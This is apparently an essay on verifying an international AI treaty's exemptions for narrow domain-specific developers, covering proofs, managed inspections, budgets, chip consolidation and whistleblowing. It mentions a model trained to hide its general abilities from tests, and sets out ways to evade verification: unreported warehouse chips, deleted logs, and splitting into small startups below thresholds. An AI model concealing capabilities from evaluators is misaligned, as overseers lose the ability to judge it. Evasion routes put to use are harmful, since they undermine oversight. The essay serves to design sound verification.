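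Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume more pessimistically that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification must cover small data centres too. They propose that states install special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre, whose machines and software every side has examined. A developer could send its encrypted records there, and the machines would run the agreed check and release only the result. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

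Checking hardware in every department that owns one server would be excessive. Sending records to a shared data centre would suit small developers much better, because they would need only an internet connection and tidy files. It might also suit the drug company, if it believed that the encryption worked and that neither the American nor the Chinese government could read its records.

### Proofs that show nothing else

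Zero-knowledge proofs would, in principle, make the trusted computer unnecessary. They let a developer show that it ran a particular program on particular data and obtained a particular model, without revealing the data or the model. The inspector needs only the fingerprints and a short proof file, which an ordinary laptop can check. A drug company could prove that a public filter had accepted every training document as chemistry without revealing any of them, although the proof's value would depend on how accurate the filter is.

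The obstacle is that producing the proof takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself, by Baker and colleagues' rough estimate. The drug company's cluster finishes a fine-tuning run of 10^20 FLOP in less than two minutes, but at that ratio it would need about 19 months to prove the run. A laboratory with eight H100s would need 200 years. Researchers are making these methods faster, but even after a thousandfold improvement, the laboratory would need more than two months of computing to prove a run that inspectors could repeat in an afternoon.

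For small developers, it is therefore practical to combine fingerprints, saved copies and a plain rerun. Proofs might first become useful for narrow questions that need little computing, such as whether a file the company won't show has the length and format it declared.

### The biological protocol

Diplomats have already tried to send inspectors into laboratories like those of the exempted developers. In 1994, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate a protocol that would add the checks the convention lacked. By spring 2001, the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a complete draft. Under it, the most relevant laboratories and factories would file declarations, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and a state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. The host would decide how much the inspectors saw on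 the random visits.

The American drug industry's trade association accepted weapons inspections that investigated specific accusations but opposed random visits. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, and a few cells on a swab are enough to regrow it. Companies also feared that a visit from weapons inspectors would hurt their reputations. A model's parameters are even easier to steal than a microbe, because a thief only needs to copy a file.

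Several governments held practice visits to test whether inspections would expose trade secrets. Canada and the Netherlands inspected a large vaccine factory together in 1993, and Britain and Brazil held a joint visit in 1996. The teams generally reported that they could judge whether a site matched its declared purpose without learning its trade secrets. But the hosts had volunteered and had nothing to hide, so the exercises could not show whether inspections would catch cheating.

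In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes would make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would not catch states that cheated and would put American biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed and the group has not met since. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, also attributes the collapse to disputes over export controls. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, in CBW Magazine (2025), think the convention is unlikely to become stronger soon, but that any future attempt to strengthen it will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

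The two American complaints conflicted. Making the visits searching enough to catch a cheat would have made them more intrusive, while keeping them mild to reassure companies made them less convincing. A treaty on domain AI would face the same companies or their successors, since Lilly, Roche and Bristol Myers Squibb now own the clusters.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules let a site protect confidential information while still answering the inspectors' question. During a challenge inspection, the host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment with sheets, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, and ask inspectors to pick a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Logging off computers does little to hinder a chemical inspection, but inspectors at an AI developer would need to examine the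 computers.

An AI treaty would need its own list. The table suggests what the drug company might show and withhold.

| Inspectors' question | What the company shows | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Do the declared jobs account for the chips? | The scheduling log, with code numbers in place of project names | Which disease each project concerns |
| Is this the registered model? | The fingerprint, computed while inspectors watch | The parameters |
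| Do the data come from one field? | A random sample, read on the company's own screen | Everything outside the sample |
| Did these data produce this model? | A rerun on a sealed machine that reports only a match or a mismatch | The code and data |
| Can the model do unrelated work? | Answers to the inspectors' questions | The parameters |

Each option in the table has a drawback. For instance, if the company keeps the parameters, inspectors can prompt the model but can't fine-tune a copy to bring out hidden abilities. The treaty could let inspectors fine-tune a copy on the company's premises, using a machine that they wipe before leaving.

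Reading the data is the hardest part to manage, because 300 random documents from a drug company's files might include the structure of an unpatented molecule. Inspectors who are chemists would understand what they saw, but other inspectors might not notice a document that didn't belong. As a compromise, software could sort the sample and show inspectors only the documents it can't recognise as chemistry.

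### More assurance, more exposure

Daley (2026), in War on the Rocks, doubts that careful rules can remove this conflict. He recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not a technical finding. The two sides failed to agree and signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

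He argues that with AI, familiar verification problems make each other worse. More assurance requires more access, which exposes valuable information. Restricting access protects the information but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden run in a set of records is also good at extracting secrets from them. Inspected states must also consider what an adversary could learn from stored records with future systems.

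Daley is discussing a deal between the United States and China to declare large training runs, but the argument also applies here. A year of the drug company's scheduling logs, even without project names, shows when it began a large project. Anyone who combined the logs with the company's job advertisements and patent filings might work out what the project was.

Part of the best reply comes from Daley, who wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the answer about compliance is technically separate from everything else and the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it conjecture whether this can work for the largest clusters against a hostile state. A sealed rerun that outputs one word comes close to filterable monitoring, and it would be easiest to try on small models.

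Exempted developers also differ from the laboratories that worry Daley. He draws on a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about access that reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a crisis or war. Access to a university's protein model reveals little of that kind, and the university usually intends to publish the model. Commercial secrets lose value with time, so inspectors could examine last year's runs instead of this month's, though they would learn about violations later. These points are only partly reassuring, because commercial secrets were among the reasons the biological protocol failed.

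The treaty body can also limit how many developers face the conflict. If it presumes that models trained from scratch on measurements are narrow, its inspectors only need to confirm the type of training data. The conflict is sharpest for companies that train language models on their own confidential documents. They may have to let inspectors read some of the documents, or use someone else's language model without modifying it.

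## What the methods cost together, and who should pay

None of the four methods works alone. Inspectors need declarations to know where to go, a cloud bill can show that a declaration left something out, and only an examination of the model can show whether it is narrow. The table shows how the methods fit together.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
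| Declarations | Who the developers are, which chips they own and what they claim to have trained | Whatever a developer leaves out | Cloud reports for rented chips, spot inspections for unexplained hours on declared chips |
| Cloud reports | That a run took place, its rough size and who paid | The model's purpose, chips the developer owns, small jobs | Registration for the purpose and base model, declarations for owned chips |
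| Registration | Which model each one came from and what its developer has changed since | Unregistered models | Spot inspections of a developer's disks, cloud companies that ask for a registration number |
| Spot inspections | Whether the records, the data and the model match | Undeclared sites, and every developer that inspectors do not visit that year | Declarations and cloud reports, which direct inspectors to the likeliest violators |

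Some violations would get past all four methods. Suppose a firm bought 90 H100s from a reseller before the treaty took effect and put them in a warehouse. It uses no cloud provider and files nothing, and inspectors don't routinely visit undeclared sites. The chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over four months. An employee could also fine-tune a downloaded language model over a weekend on one office server, copy the result to a portable drive and delete the logs. Or a developer could declare and register everything truthfully except that it had trained the model to hide its general abilities, and the tests might miss them.

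A group with more money could split into 25 startups with 16 H100s each, all within MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. The treaty body would see them as separate small protein companies. Together, their 400 chips would be worth about $12.5 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if they worked as one cluster. They would be slower over ordinary internet connections, and nobody knows by how much.

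### A budget for 3,000 developers

The budgets of two existing agencies suggest roughly what the four methods would cost. The OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), nuclear verification will cost €171.4 million in 2026, and the agency would need another €40.2 million for verification work that its regular budget does not cover.

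Salaries and benefits take 74% of the IAEA's operating budget of €436 million. The agency has about 2,500 staff (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*), so it spends roughly €175,000 a year on each of them, including travel, offices and equipment. That is probably an underestimate, because voluntary contributions pay for some of the staff.

The table applies this figure to 3,000 exempted developers in three tiers. A developer in the top tier could perform 10^24 FLOP within about a month, and one in the bottom tier has no more than MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The numbers of developers and staff-days are guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

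| Assumption or result | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents owned or regularly rented | More than 400 | 17 to 400 | 16 or fewer |
| Developers | 100 | 500 | 2,400 |
| Staff-days a year on each developer's declarations | 20 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Staff-days a year on its registered models | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Staff-days a year on its cloud reports | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Spot inspections a year in the whole tier | 100 | 100 | 40 |
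| Staff-days per inspection | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Total staff-days | 9,500 | 5,900 | 3,960 |
| Annual cost per developer | €107,000 | €13,000 | €1,900 |
| Annual cost of the tier | €10.7 million | €6.6 million | €4.4 million |

The model allows eight inspector-days on site for small and medium developers and 20 for large ones, close to the OPCW's figures for ordinary and Schedule 2 plants. It then triples both numbers to cover preparation, travel and reports.

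The three tiers need 19,360 staff-days a year, or 97 people working 200 days each. The IAEA spends 22% of its operating budget on management and administration. If the treaty body spent the same share, it would employ about 125 people and cost about €22 million a year, roughly a quarter of the OPCW's budget.

For comparison, the treaty body's 240 inspections would cost €34 million at the OPCW's rate per inspection and €14 million at the IAEA's rate per field activity. The OPCW has approved a verification budget of €34.2 million and 241 industry inspections for 2027, or €142,000 per inspection, though that budget also covers handling declarations and checks on chemical weapons themselves. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, or about €57,000 per activity at its 2026 budget.

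An extra inspection costs less than the average one. The OPCW will make 31 more inspections in 2027 than in 2026, and its verification budget will rise by €963,000, or about €31,000 for each extra inspection. The model's average is €34,000 before administration. So the treaty body could double its inspections without doubling its budget, if it could hire enough people who understand both machine learning and biology.

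The estimate could be far too low because it leaves out the on-site approvals that MIRI's draft requires for each run above 10^22 FLOP. If each large developer made one such run a week, and each approval took two inspectors one day, the treaty body would need 52 more inspectors and another €12 million. With a run every day, it would need 365 more inspectors and another €82 million, almost the entire budget of the OPCW. A presumption of approval for protein and weather models would avoid most of this.

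The estimate also assumes that developers stay in their tiers. If the thresholds fell as algorithms improved, and half of the small developers needed the same attention as medium ones, the budget would rise by about €14 million. Chemical inspectors have never had to plan for this, because 200 tonnes of solvent is as dangerous now as it was in 1997.

Developers would bear costs too. Suppose a large developer needs one full-time employee for compliance, a medium one needs 20 working days a year and a small one needs three days, at €400 a day. The total would be €14.9 million a year, of which small developers would pay €2.9 million. This excludes cloud companies' costs, which are hard to estimate.

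Compliance is a minor expense for the drug company. The treaty body would spend about €107,000 a year monitoring a cluster worth $31 million, and the company might spend €80,000 on its own compliance. But for a startup that rents $500 of computing to fine-tune a language model, the startup and the treaty body would together spend about €3,000 a year on checks, roughly six times the cost of the computing.

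### How inspectorates get their money

Member states pay for almost all of the OPCW's work. Their assessed contributions, set by an agreed scale, supply €80 million of the 2026 budget. The OPCW does not bill chemical companies for inspections. States that possess chemical weapons, or the factories that made them, must reimburse the cost of checking them, but the OPCW expects only €248,000 from this in 2026 because there is little left to check.

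Under this arrangement, a chemical company has no financial reason to resent a visit, but the inspectorate depends on governments that pay late. Thirty-two states were in arrears when the OPCW adopted its budget, and the agency regularly draws on a reserve fund to cover the shortfall. The IAEA has repeated cash shortages too, which the EU attributes to late payments.

The IAEA's regular budget is also not keeping up with its work, a problem that would be worse for an AI treaty body. Its members agreed to hold the budget at the same nominal level in 2026 and 2027, removing a 3.8% annual increase for inflation, while the amount of nuclear material it supervises continues to grow. The director-general's chief of cabinet complained to Di Sario that inspectors are now expected to spend ten hours in economy class before inspecting a nuclear plant.

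Flat budgets tend to protect inspections at the expense of new methods. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while better instruments, data systems and laboratories depend heavily on voluntary contributions from governments and other partners. Nuclear inspectors can manage with this arrangement because their basic instruments already exist, but an AI treaty body would start without most of its instruments. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed need years of research before anyone could use them. If that research relied on donations, the United States and China would probably be the main donors, and each would have reason to distrust a tool the other had paid for. Research should therefore be part of the assessed budget, which makes €22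 million a minimum.

### Watching the chips instead

Article V of MIRI's draft instead focuses more on supervising hardware than on who owns it. Governments would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites, and the owners would keep using their chips remotely. For example, a university might move a server of 18 H100-equivalents to a regional computing centre, and its biologists would log in from their offices.

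Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections. They reject a voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse to join, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls built into the chips, which would let it permit more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

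Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so chip sales are easier to follow. In the simple version, which needs no new technology, inspectors count the chips in each building and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In the more advanced version, servers around the world would signal a chip and time its replies, which limits how far away it can be. This would reveal only the chip's general location and spare a laboratory a visit from inspectors. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

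Consolidating exempted developers' chips would reduce the number of places to watch. In the cost model, 600 developers have more than 16 H100-equivalents each. If their chips ended up in 60 sites, keeping one inspector at each site day and night would take about five people per site, or 300 in all, more than twice the staff of the four-method regime. If the United States and China each insisted on having their own inspector, it would take 600. With cameras, seals and a monthly visit by two inspectors, about 22 people would be enough. Staffing would therefore depend on how much the two governments trust cameras. The IAEA already relies heavily on remote monitoring, described as critical in its budget, but it uses cameras to detect movements of nuclear material, while an AI inspector needs to know what a stationary chip is computing.

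The table compares the two approaches from a laboratory's point of view.

| Laboratory | Under the four methods | Under chip consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company with 1,000 H100-equivalents | Declarations, full register entries, a visit every year | Its own data centre could become a monitored site, with inspectors or cameras always present |
| University group with an 18-unit server | Chip register, model entries, a visit about every five years | The server moves to another building, and the group loses physical control of it |
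| Startup with eight H100s | Short entries, a visit about every 60 years | No change |
| Startup that rents chips | Identity checks and cloud reports | Little change, since its provider's chips are already in a monitored site |

Moving a server is inconvenient for some groups but easy for others, since many universities already keep their computers in shared facilities. It would be hardest for hospitals whose patient data may not leave the premises, and for laboratories whose microscopes or sequencing machines send terabytes of data to a computer in the next room. The four methods leave the equipment where it is, but researchers have to do much more paperwork.

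Consolidation is better at catching runs that developers leave out of their declarations, because someone other than the owner can see every hour a chip works in a monitored site. Consolidation is no better at showing that a model is narrow, so the treaty body would have to keep the register and some of the document checks.

Consolidation also has a gap between MIRI's legal limit and about 100 chips, because MIRI's researchers expect serious difficulty finding clusters smaller than that. Honest owners in this range, such as a university with 50 chips, would move them, but a dishonest firm with 90 in a warehouse would keep them there and risk being caught. Tracking every new chip from the factory would narrow the gap as old chips wear out. It would not close the gap soon, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however many are monitored, as Scher and colleagues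 point out.

### Evidence from people

The four methods cannot detect the warehouse with 90 chips, but the people who work there can see it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Both have long been used in other fields and can test almost any kind of claim, including claims about models, development practices and chip production. National intelligence agencies can add evidence from intercepted messages, shipping records and informants.

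Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.95^k, where k is the number of people who know.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The 5% is invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. But if it is right, the chance that someone reports a secret known to only two people is about six times the cost model's 1.7% chance that a small developer receives a spot inspection. A telephone line and a few lawyers to handle reports may be the cheapest part of the regime.

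A hypothetical ten-person startup has two founders, four engineers, three biologists and an office manager. It has declared a protein model, but one founder and one engineer are also fine-tuning a language model into a general assistant that they hope to sell abroad. The biologists don't know about the assistant, but the office manager has noticed that the cloud bill doubled in March.

The engineer who knows probably owns shares that would be worthless if the company closed. The independence assumption fails here because everyone who knows expects to profit. If the engineer does report it, the founder will guess who it was, because no one else could have done it. Anonymity can protect someone who reports a company of 5,000 people, but here the treaty body would have to hide that there had been a report at all. It could add the startup to the year's list of random visits, so that the inspection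 looked routine. That would work only if the treaty body really did visit some small developers at random, which is a reason to keep the 40 visits even though they catch few violators directly.

The treaty could also make reporting more likely by compensating people for lost shares, protecting those who report in good faith even if they are wrong, and accepting reports from former employees, who have less to lose. Small companies often lose staff, so a company may have several former employees after two years.

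Inspectors could also interview each person separately, asking simple questions such as which models they used last month and why the cloud bill rose. The biologists and the office manager have no reason to lie and know enough to contradict a false story. Ten half-hour interviews would take one inspector a day. The founder could coach the staff beforehand, but that would mean telling them there was something to hide.

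Intelligence agencies are unlikely to notice such a company. They look for large chip purchases, unusual power use and government secrecy, and a firm that rents a few servers shows none of these. Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey with well-resourced governments in mind as the likely violators, and intelligence is probably the best evidence available against governments. But an agency allowed to watch exempted foreign biotech companies for treaty violations would also see their trade secrets.

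Informing is also much more dangerous in some countries than in others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers to strengthen authoritarian control. They argue that uncontrolled AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian control, and suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. These would do little to protect a doctoral student whose own government is the violator. A treaty body would therefore get more reports from open societies than from closed ones, and should not treat a lack of reports from a closed society as evidence of compliance.

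### Are small developers worth watching?

The model spends €4.4 million a year on the 2,400 small developers, and takes up 7,200 days of their time. People who think this a waste could argue as follows:

1. A small developer's own chips cannot train a powerful general-purpose model.
2. A small developer can fine-tune a downloaded model, but so can anyone else who has the same file.
3. Checking small developers therefore prevents very little harm.
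4. The checks cost money, time and confidentiality.
5. The treaty body should therefore leave small developers alone.

People who want the checks could reply with an argument of their own:

1. Some organisations will want to train prohibited models.
2. An organisation can pass itself off as one or more small exempted developers at little cost.
3. If nobody checks small developers, nobody will notice.
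4. The computing needed for a prohibited model falls every year.
5. An unchecked exemption will therefore become the way round the treaty.

Small developers that have too few chips to do harm now may have enough later, as training algorithms improve. Eight H100s would need four years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under two months. Small clusters may gain less than that from better algorithms, so a sensible treaty would review the question every year or two instead of settling it permanently.

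The sceptics' best point is the one about downloaded models. In MIRI's draft, nobody needs permission to train or fine-tune a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. A ten-person startup that stays below that level doesn't need an exemption, so whether its model is narrow makes no legal difference. The exemption matters only for larger runs, where a domain developer receives permission that others would not get, and medium and large developers do most of those runs. Under a stricter treaty that banned all general-purpose training outside a joint project, every small laboratory's claim to be narrow would matter.

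Defenders of checks can answer that the treaty body must still know that a small developer is small. The 25 startups with 16 chips each are the hard case, since each would be harmless if it were what it claimed to be. But to set up this disguise, somebody has to register 25 companies, buy chips through each one, and find staff in all of them who will keep quiet. Ownership checks and records of chip sales would probably expose the arrangement more reliably than a visit to any one of the 25. The case for watching small developers is therefore a case for checking identity, purchases and connections between companies, which costs much less than examining their science.

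Since 1974, states with little or no nuclear material have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which simplifies their nuclear safeguards. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a revised text. Fifteen states still had the old version in 2024, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. Advocates of checks can fairly cite this as an exemption for the harmless that governments came to regret. Sceptics can reply that the IAEA did not subject these states to the same safeguards as states with large nuclear programmes. The revised protocol is still a light regime, but it lets inspectors ask questions and visit.

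That seems the right model for small AI developers. They would file a short register entry and accept a very small chance of a visit, and their staff would have a number to call. The treaty body would not test their models unless something prompted it to. It could automate the cloud and register work on this tier, cutting it to a quarter of a day per developer, and put the savings toward medium developers, who have up to 400 H100-equivalents and are visited only every five years.

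Even three days a year is a burden for a university group with no administrator. Academics would be right to object if the treaty made them pay for it, since they gain nothing from a frontier monopoly and most of them publish their work. The opposing view is that every regulated activity involves paperwork, and that universities already absorb the cost of rules on patient data, animal experiments and dangerous microbes. Universities also benefit from the exemption, because without it the larger academic models, such as Evo 2, would be illegal.

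Governments could require research funders to add the cost to grants. At €1,200 per group, it would be a negligible part of almost any grant that pays for computing. The treaty body should supply the logging software free, so that laboratories don't each have to build their own, and should directly help universities in poorer countries.

It would be safer for states to fund the inspectorate through assessed contributions and for companies to meet their own compliance costs than to fund everything through a levy on large companies. If 80 of the 100 large developers are companies, a levy of about €310,000 a year each, around 1% of the price of the drug company's cluster, would pay for the whole inspectorate and for all the time that small developers spend on compliance. This would protect the inspectorate from governments that pay late, but make it dependent on the firms it inspects, which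 could threaten to move or lobby together for a smaller budget. A modest levy could instead go into a separate fund for universities, over which the companies would have no say.
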